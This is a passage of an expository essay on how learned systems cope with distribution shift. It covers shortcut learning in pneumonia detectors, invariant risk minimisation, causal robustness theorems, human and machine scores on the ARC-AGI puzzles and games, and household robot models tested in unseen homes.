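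A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart, which turned out to be easy. A network trained to do this recognised 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It drew on a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without a mistake in 6,254 images. The researchers later found that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a detector built for one hospital could learn a similar shortcut by recognising the machine.

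A network can recognise which hospital an image came from, but this does not prove that a pneumonia detector does so. Zech and colleagues tested this with five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In each set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at both, the detector scored 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The higher scores at the two training hospitals are strong evidence that the detectors used the hospital as a cue. The drop in Indiana is less certain because of the small number of cases.

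Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The 2018 detector worked on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and its scores are a poor guide to how well current medical software performs. But other networks can fail for the same reason on other kinds of images, and a toy problem with coloured digits makes the effect easy to calculate.

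### Why minimising average error selects colour

Arjovsky and colleagues took grey images of handwritten digits and labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels and treated the result as the correct answers. A classifier that uses only a digit's shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time, even if it reads every digit correctly.

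Next they coloured the digits red if the right answer was 1 and green if it was 0, but gave some digits the opposite colour. These exceptions made up 20% of one training set and 10% of another, so colour predicted the answer correctly 80% and 90% of the time. In the test set 90% of the digits were exceptions, so colour did so only 10% of the time.

Suppose a network learns from the two training sets in equal parts. A rule based on shape misclassifies 25% of the examples. A rule based on colour misclassifies 20% of one set and 10% of the other, an average of 15%, so training to minimise average error favours the colour rule.

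The rule with the fewest errors uses colour alone, because colour is right in about 65% of the cases where the two cues disagree. Colour is right and shape is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. Ten times as many examples from the same two sets would only make this clearer. In the test, the same rule is right 10% of the time.

A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 87.4% of images correctly in training and 17.1% in the test. When they removed the colour beforehand, it classified 73.5% correctly in training and 73.0% in the test. The network could therefore learn shapes, but ordinary training led it to rely on colour because doing so gave higher training accuracy.

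### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training pools its examples, which discards the information about where each one came from. In the digits, that information reveals that colour is the shortcut, because colour's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between the training sets while shape's stays at 75%. Invariant risk minimisation, a method proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a rule that is equally appropriate in every training set, or "environment".

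It splits the model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the picture into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the method searches for the Φ and w that

minimise R₁(w∘Φ) + R₂(w∘Φ) + … , on condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment taken separately.

If Φ keeps the colour, no w can meet the condition, because the best classifier would be 80% confident that a red digit is a 1 in one environment and 90% confident in the other. If Φ keeps only the shape, 75% confidence is right in both.

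This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version turns it into a penalty. Imagine a dial, set to 1, that multiplies the network's output and so makes all its answers more or less confident. If turning the dial slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, the network was not at its best there. Training minimises

the sum over environments of Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ as one turns the dial)²

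where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For the digits, one can work this out by hand using the standard loss for probabilities, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A colour model with 85% confidence is overconfident in one environment and too cautious in the other. Its slopes are +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A shape model with 75% confidence has slopes of zero. But the colour model's losses sum to 0.845 and the shape model's to 1.125, so the formula gives the shape model the lower total only if λ is more than about 19.

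With a suitable λ, invariant risk minimisation classified 70.8% of images correctly in training and 66.9% in the test. Its accuracy was about 17 points lower than ordinary training on familiar data but 50 points higher on the reversed data, and nobody had to specify that colour was the problem.

The method has three requirements, however. The training data must record which environment each example came from. The shortcut must also vary between environments. If colour had been right 85% of the time in both training sets, it would have looked as stable as shape. Finally, some rule must hold in every environment, including those not seen in training. In causal terms, the environments may differ in almost anything except how the answer depends on its direct causes.

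The mathematical guarantee is also limited to linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the number of input features. With ten features and a representation that reduces them to a single number, it requires about 20. Photographs have many thousands of pixels, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a comparable result for neural networks. In their experiments, however, two environments were often enough.

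### Ordinary training catches up

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, soon gave it a much harder test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, each divided into parts such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained on all parts but one, tested on the part they had left out, and put the same effort into tuning each method's settings. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

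Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point with any of them. Their ordinary training also beat every result they could find in earlier papers. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures).

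The coloured digits were one of the seven collections, and even there the advantage depended on how the researchers chose the settings. When they used held-back training data, ordinary training averaged 52.0% over the three environments and invariant risk minimisation 51.8%. Invariant risk minimisation did clearly better, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when they chose the settings using pictures from the test environment. Somebody about to install a detector in an unfamiliar hospital usually has no labelled pictures from there to choose settings with.

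Other researchers had similar trouble with invariant risk minimisation. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on a different set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways. The method never did better than ordinary training, while removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of the method failed on further variants, including some in which colour was the stable cue and shape was unstable.

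These results count against the method more than against its account of the problem. Six of the seven collections probably involve only covariate shift, so a rule that reads the objects correctly works everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that ordinary training does well on such problems, because people label pictures by looking at them, in much the same way everywhere. Only the coloured digits had a cue whose meaning reversed. A tie averaged over collections like these is weak evidence of how the methods would compare in a hospital where the choice of X-ray machine predicts the diagnosis.

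Ordinary training did not solve the problem either. Networks trained this way correctly classified 47.2% of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in new places, and 41.2% of images in the largest collection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether a network that has seen only photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons. They point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect some labelled ones.

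### What a robust system must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that a system that copes with enough kinds of change must have learned an approximate causal model.

Their theorem describes the world as a set of variables, some of which cause others. The system observes some of the variables and makes a decision, which earns a score. Its regret, δ, is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. A local shift changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by forcing a barometer's needle down or moving an object in an image. A mixed shift applies different local shifts with chosen probabilities.

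The system's regret must be at most δ under every mixed shift. If δ is zero, an observer can use the system's decisions to exactly reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the score. If δ is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing.

The barometer from the first section illustrates this. A forecaster earns a point for each correct yes-or-no forecast of a storm, and the ordinary chance of a storm is 10%. Someone forces the needle down and tells the forecaster so, and a fictional machine creates a storm with probability q. The total chance of a storm is then q + (1 − q) × 0.1. A perfect forecaster switches from "no" to "yes" when this total passes 50%, which happens when q is about 0.44.

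An observer who knows nothing about weather, but sees the forecaster switch at 0.44, can work backwards through the equation to find that the chance of a storm without the machine is 10%. Since this is the same as when nobody touches the needle, the needle does not cause storms. A forecaster who believed that the needle caused storms would already have said "yes" with q at zero. If the forecaster were slightly off and switched at 0.47, the observer would calculate 6% instead of 10%. The proof applies the same method to every variable that matters.

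The theorem requires that the system's decisions not affect the relevant surroundings and that the best decision depend on the state of the world. It excludes rare, finely balanced cases. The system must also cope with shifts in every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. The theorem assumes that the system knows which shift has happened, but this makes the conclusion stronger, because coping with unannounced shifts is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

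The theorem does not show that any existing system is this robust, or that training on a large enough data set will produce one that is. Richens and Everitt stress that a system cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. The theorem also shows only that the causal information is present in the system's decisions, so the system need not contain anything like a causal diagram that it consults.

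Most real tasks require robustness to fewer shifts than Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes. A pneumonia detector has to handle new machines, new patients and new disease rates, which are a tiny part of the theorem's set of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they have not proved how much. They also note that some changes do not fit their framework naturally, such as the arrival of new variables, which is to be expected in an open environment.

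Later work has begun to fill some of the gaps. A follow-up paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the theorem to tasks in which decisions affect the surroundings, as Richens and Everitt had expected would be possible. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers shifts that the planner is not told about. The planner keeps probabilities over both the current state of the world and the shift that may have occurred, and it accounts for both uncertainties when choosing what to do. The paper proves that this preserves a mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on. The planner starts with a causal model, so the result does not show how a system would get one from camera images.

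### More data, or more varied data

The alternative remedy is to keep the training method and widen the data. The coloured digits show why this can work. If developers add digits from an environment like the test, where colour is right only 10% of the time, colour's overall accuracy falls below shape's 75% once the new digits exceed about 13% of the training data. The rule with the fewest errors then follows shape. A network trained to predict probabilities would still use colour to adjust its confidence until the share reached about 47%, at which point colour predicts nothing. This approach requires no causal theory or environment labels, but someone has to find pictures in which the shortcut fails.

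Data augmentation produces such pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. For example, a network that sees every digit in random colours cannot learn anything from colour. But the developers have to know or guess which features to remove, and randomising colours would do harm in a task where colour matters, such as reading traffic lights.

The sheer quantity of training data helps much less. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training pictures as CIFAR-10, and they are larger and more varied, yet Recht and colleagues found ImageNet classifiers no more robust to a rebuilt test. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in difficulty. In the X-ray study, which is more informative, the detector trained on both large sources scored 0.815 in Indiana, while the detectors trained on one scored 0.725 and 0.756. This suggests that variety helped, although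 the margins of error overlap. But in the experiment with five training sets, all the detectors had the same number of images from the same two sources, and the ones whose sources differed in disease rate did worse in Indiana. Adding a second hospital can remove shortcuts that work only in the first, but it can also create a new one if the hospital an image came from now predicts the disease.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compared models that were given a diagram of what influences what with models that were not. When the models trained on matched data and could observe everything, the diagram made no direct difference to their errors in unfamiliar conditions. It helped when part of the scene was hidden or the layout changed, in one setting by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Including interventions (deliberate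 changes to what would otherwise have happened) in the training data helped the models handle more agents than before. The experiments used small simulated worlds, and the benefit did not extend to raw distance-sensor readings. The researchers judged it practically intractable to learn robust causal structure from such readings with few interventions.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) surveys research on object detectors, which have to find the objects in a scene as well as name them. Detectors that perform well under their training conditions often get much worse with a new sensor, different weather or another country. Finding objects adds another way to fail, because many detectors first propose regions that might contain something and then classify each region. If fog hides a pedestrian and the first stage proposes no region there, improving the second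 stage won't help detect the pedestrian. The error bound from Ben-David and collaborators also does not carry over directly, because it assumes a fixed supply of inputs, whereas the second stage of these detectors gets its inputs from the first.

This is good evidence that distribution shift remains a practical problem in 2026, but weak evidence against varied data as a remedy. In the standard experiment, researchers train a detector on labelled pictures from one setting and then adapt it to another, so the results mostly show what happens when the original data are narrow. A company whose cars have filmed many cities in all weathers starts with more varied data. Its detector may still rely on a shortcut if the footage includes too few scenes where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, which can't be judged from the total hours of footage.

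## People and machines on puzzles neither has seen

More varied training data leave fewer situations that are new to a system, but an open environment will always contain some. One way to measure how a system handles new situations is to give it puzzles that neither it nor its developers have seen, and to give people the same puzzles. The best-known test of this kind is the ARC-AGI series (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019.

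### Buying skill with practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a machine's skill at a known task is poor evidence of its intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other things too. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can give it almost any level of skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. KataGo, which generates its own training data through self-play, is an extreme case. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

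Chollet describes generalisation as a matter of degree. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers could not foresee, as with a fully self-driving car or a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 Chollet credited only living things with it. A test of broad or extreme generalisation must use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the developers can solve the tasks themselves and write their solution into the program.

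### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, with no grid larger than 30 by 30 cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell, and the answer is correct only if every cell is right.

In one of Chollet's simplest puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Suppose the gap between them is three cells in the first example and five in the next. "Move red three cells" fits only the first example, while "move red until it touches blue" fits both. People tend to think of the second rule early because they already expect objects to hold together and to affect each other by contact. The puzzles assume this kind of knowledge, along with an understanding of goals, small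 numbers and basic geometry, but no language or facts.

Puzzles in the second version combine several rules. One has a rectangular frame with holes in it, and coloured objects elsewhere on the grid. In the solution only the framed area remains, and its holes are filled with colour. Cropping the grid to the frame gives the right size but not the colours. The solver also has to notice that each hole has the same shape as one of the objects but a different size, then rescale each object to fit its hole.

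### Scores on the grid puzzles

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 over the next four years, yet the best score rose only to about 34%. The large gains came from systems that adapt during the test. Some write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, some search for a program that reproduces the example pairs, and some train further on the puzzle's own examples. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more computing power, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

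Whether 88% beats people depends on who is tested. Two testers who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but they were not a random sample. *H-ARC* (2024) gave 1,729 online workers five puzzles each and allowed three attempts at each one. They averaged 76.2% on the easier training puzzles and 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles, though 98.8% of all the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. *Fast and flexible* (2021) found an average of 83.8% on 40 of the training puzzles, but only 38.1% on the hardest.

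People and programs also failed differently. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes a puzzle that required copying an object into a rectangle. One person copied it correctly but deleted the original, while the leading program of the time did not seem to have a concept of copying at all. The person's answer showed a grasp of the rule, but right-or-wrong scoring counts it the same as the program's.

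For the second version, released in March 2025, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person. They paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. They included a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least part of it. The best models scored 3% at launch, whereas the official leaderboard lists people at 100%.

The 100% figure for humans means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 20% chance of solving it, the chance that two or more succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%. A puzzle that four in five people fail will therefore usually qualify as solvable by humans. Participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average at 53% or lower on the puzzles used to score commercial models. It also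 points out that the payment scheme rewarded people for skipping hard puzzles, so they might have done better with a reason to persist.

Models have passed both figures. The forum post records 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at $1.90 per puzzle, and later 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think. In the annual competition, programs run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% there in 2025, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports 91.25% in December 2026.

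Some of this progress may come from practice. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used green for the number 3 and magenta for 6. That is the usual colour code for these puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. The Foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, have covered the space of possible puzzles with millions of generated ones. If so, a new puzzle needs only local generalisation from similar ones.

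### Games without instructions

The Foundation responded in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The display changes only when the player acts, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The 110 private games use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games helps less.

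The Foundation recorded 486 people trying 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game and one attempt each. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. A system's score on a level is

(median number of actions by people who completed the level ÷ number of actions by the system)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human median gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. At launch the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

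A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", since the metric guarantees a high human score and hides superhuman play. The first objection is largely right, because the median excludes people who did not complete the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) were completed. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another. Someone who completes only the first five levels of a seven-level game at the median pace scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 15/28, or 54%. An ordinary person would therefore score well below 100%, though far above the models of March 2026.

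By September the models had caught up with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December.

| Version | People | Best machine score at or near launch | Later machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% average for online workers | 20% (2020) | 88% (late 2024) |
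| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 66% of attempted test grids | 3% | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 42% of attempts at public games finished | 0.5% | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up (December 2026) |

The columns of the table do not all refer to the same puzzles, and the human figures for the third version are completion rates, which cannot be compared with the machines' efficiency scores. But in every version the best machines went from far below people to roughly level with them or better, and in the third, this took six months.

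### Memory during the test

The two December figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from different ways of connecting a model to the game. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

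The standard set-up makes it easier to compare companies, but the adapter is the fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning between one key press and the next. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. Some earlier add-on software did. One package, built by researchers who had studied three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game and left it at 0% on a third. (People found that third game hard too, and only 2 of 14 finished it.)

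A model can learn a game in this way without changing its network. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that test a guess about the rules with a short series of actions. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files they consult later. Running an open model offline on a single graphics card, the agents scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. KataGo's fixed network had no such way to learn from a defeat.

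Researchers disagree about which ability held earlier systems back. *ARC-AGI-3* rules out perception, because models that failed a game could solve it from the same input when given a good hand-written strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. Both could be right about different games. A hand-written strategy may also include what to look for, which would weaken the first paper's case against perception.

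### What people bring to a new task

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues gave an influential account of why people learn new tasks so quickly. Even infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other (intuitive physics), and they interpret other people's movements as attempts to reach goals (intuitive psychology). Older learners explain what they see with causal models, build new ideas from familiar parts, and learn faster as they gain experience of similar tasks. These abilities usually let someone who has seen an unfamiliar letter once recognise it in different handwriting and copy it.

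Lake and colleagues illustrated the gap with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's 2015 system trained on the game for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the human tester practised, and earned less than a tenth of that person's score. Later versions came close to the human score but still needed far more practice than a person. Lake and colleagues also stressed that people are more flexible. Someone who knows the game can immediately try for the lowest possible score, whereas that kind of program would have to train again.

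GPT-6 Astra's results undo much of this contrast. It usually needed fewer actions than people in games that were new to it. ARC Prize also observed it writing down the games' mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state of play. This is close to the model-building that Lake and colleagues described, and it is unsurprising, given Richens and Everitt's theorem, in a system that copes with many kinds of change. But the model learned to do this from a huge amount of training data, which possibly included similar games. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. Practice on similar games would have taught the model useful strategies, but it still had to work out the rules of the private games.

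People also bring prior knowledge to new tasks. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed a simple game so that ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked or behaved in familiar ways. People's average time to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty, so much of their apparent talent for learning a new game was knowledge they already had. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to compare what a person learns in childhood with a language model's training data.

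The scores therefore no longer support the claim that people can infer unfamiliar rules from a few observations and learned systems cannot. Machines may still need far more experience beforehand than people do, but the scores do not measure this, because ARC-AGI-3 starts counting at the first move of the game. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 each, while the Foundation paid its human testers less than $20 per game. This difference in cost may not last, since models soon became cheaper than people on ARC-AGI-2.

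### Where expertise meets uncertainty

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, offers a different reason to expect machines to struggle. Her paper *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) extends a classification by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen into four kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is nearly automatic control, such as keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, such as stopping at a red light. When no procedure fits, people need knowledge-based reasoning, which uses a mental model of the situation to predict the outcome of each option. Expertise is judgement gained from long experience, and it matters most where uncertainty is greatest.

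Cummings argues that machines suit skill-based work if their sensors are good, and rule-based work if the rules are clear and complete. They falter as uncertainty grows, because they lack the models and judgement to fill in what the rules leave out. For example, no rule settles whether a driver should trust a passer-by who is waving cars through a junction where the traffic lights have failed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a 2017 paper for the think tank Chatham House, applies the argument to weapons.

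ARC-AGI-3 directly tests one part of this argument. A player who does not know the rules or the goal has no procedure to follow, so the games require knowledge-based reasoning in almost exactly Cummings's sense, and machines now do it well. The results do less to weaken the part about uncertainty, because the player sees every cell exactly, can think for as long as necessary between moves and loses only some points for a mistake. At the junction, the car may have a poor view of the passer-by, has only seconds to decide and could kill someone, so a perfect score on the games does not show whether a machine can handle those conditions.

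People can also easily overrate human experts in unfamiliar situations. In January 2009 an airliner lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese above New York. The captain judged that he could not reach an airport and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. That June, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The crew kept pulling the nose up, never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and crashed into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Both crews were trained professionals in a situation that few pilots ever meet. An estimate of how reliable human judgement is in such situations has to include both cases, although people remember the first as proof of that judgement.

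Experiments show that people also rely on cues that usually work, and that they are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in images that imitated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Expertise does not remove the problem. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists, who had learned to look for nodules much as a classifier learns whatever its training rewards, did not notice the gorilla.

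This limits how much safety a human supervisor can add to a learned system. If the system handles ordinary cases and refers only the strange ones, the supervisor gets little practice and has to judge the cases that people find hard. One remote assistant, who advises driverless taxis from a distance, misjudged a school bus. If the supervisor watches everything, real problems are so rare that the 30% miss rate is a better estimate of how many the supervisor will miss than the 7% rate.

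## Household robots in homes they have not seen

A robot clearing up a stranger's kitchen faces two problems that a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games does not. Its own arm may hide the object it is reaching for from its cameras, and it can choose the right movement and still drop the plate. Most commercial robots avoid these problems by staying in factories and warehouses. *π0.5* (2025), an overview of a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, explains that weak generalisation is enough for a robot that never leaves one building and handles known objects in known places.

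Every home has its own layout, lighting and clutter. A robot has to pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even from a pile of dirty dishes it has never seen, and it has to recognise that shoes belong in the closet, not on the bed. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* adds that furniture leaves only narrow paths, and that towels and pillows change shape as the robot handles them. Robots also have much less training data than language models, because the internet contains very few recordings of robot movements.

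### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs commands for a robot's motors. The paper *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes one that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The model starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. Further training teaches it to output motor commands as well as text.

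Suppose someone tells the robot to "clean the bedroom". The model first uses this instruction and the images from four cameras to write a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". It then uses the subtask, three of the images and the current position of the joints to work out the next second of movement. The result is 50 sets of 18 or 19 numbers, which control the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. In symbols,

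P(subtask and movements | observations, instruction) = P(subtask | observations, instruction) × P(movements | observations, subtask)

The movements therefore depend on the original instruction only through the subtask.

To produce the movements, the model starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps, a method called flow matching. In training, engineers take a recorded movement a, mix it with random noise ω to get

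τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

for some τ between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict ω − a. If the recorded wheel speed is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the right prediction is −1.0. Subtracting a tenth of that ten times takes the robot's command from −0.2 to 0.8. The random start is useful when good demonstrations differ. If half of them pass a chair on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the chair, whereas different random starts can lead to one side or the other.

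As in the first section, training reduces an average error, which here is the difference between the model's output and what the demonstrations contain. The system has no built-in theory of physics or causal diagram, and no separate route planner or collision detector.

### A hundred homes and a great deal else

The training data included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources. Some showed robot arms fixed to a surface, which are easier to transport and so had worked in a wider range of homes. Others showed laboratory robots doing a range of jobs, including some very unlike tidying, such as grinding coffee beans. Still others were web pictures with captions and questions. People also coached the robot through chores by choosing each subtask in turn.

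Black and colleagues then tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. They used mock kitchens and bedrooms, also new to the model, for more controlled comparisons, and added bed-making. All four chores were in the training data, so only the places and the particular objects were new. The robot succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each real home, and its scores there were similar to those in the mock rooms.

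These scores give credit for partial progress. In the dishes task, the robot gets one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for putting it in the sink. If it deals with three dishes and never touches the fourth, it scores 75%, but someone still has to finish the job. The researchers also left out some trials they had cancelled because of robot failures or lack of time. This makes sense in a study of the model, but a household would count a broken robot as a failure.

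In a separate test, the robot had to move one named object out of five. The correct object was farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose it only about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence gives the following success rates for the full model and for versions trained without one source of data.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
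|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in homes | 57% | 31% |

The model scored higher on unfamiliar objects, such as a funnel and safety goggles, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the tests used different objects and only the familiar ones included dishes for the sink. Comparisons within each column are more informative. Web data made almost no difference for familiar objects but added 20 points for unfamiliar ones, probably because the model had learned from the web what such things look like. Recordings of other robots in other homes mattered most in both columns.

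### What more homes add

Black and colleagues also trained models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They trained each model on the same number of distinct examples, so any improvement came from the variety of places rather than the amount of data. Average performance on the four chores generally rose with the number of locations. A comparison model trained on data from the test rooms did about as well as the one trained on 104 other locations.

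Δ(f), the first section's term for the drop in performance between training conditions and conditions of use, had become small. The comparison rests on about 40 trials per model, so it could have missed a gap of several percentage points. The 104 locations were also enough only when combined with the other data. Without those data, performance was significantly worse, even for a model trained on the test rooms.

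Some of the remaining mistakes could happen just as easily in a familiar home. For example, the robot's arm hid a spill it was supposed to wipe, or the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times. Others came from features of the new homes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles.

Success in new homes is good evidence that varied training data can achieve much of what one might expect to require explicit causal design. A model trained in a single kitchen can learn that the sink is to the left of the window. That shortcut often fails across 104 locations, while a plate behaves the same way everywhere. Colour would fail as a shortcut in much the same way if the coloured digits came from enough different sets. Robot recordings also have an advantage over photographs because they include actions and what happened next. The network may have learned some causal structure from them, but success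 at four chores in new rooms covers far fewer changes than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires.

Training in a wider variety of homes helps less when households want different things. Two neighbours may keep the same kind of mug in different cupboards, so the correct place for it changes from home to home, which is an example of concept shift. A robot cannot learn one household's preference from other people's kitchens, so the owner has to tell it. π0.5 could handle only fairly simple instructions, and Black and colleagues left more complex preferences to future work.

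Physical Intelligence lists later extensions of the approach, including a November 2025 version that improves through its own experience and a March 2026 memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that combines skills from different tasks to use new kitchen appliances. The model also got a robot to fold laundry without training on any recordings of that robot doing so. This is a harder kind of generalisation than π0.5's, which involved familiar chores.

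### Thirty rented homes

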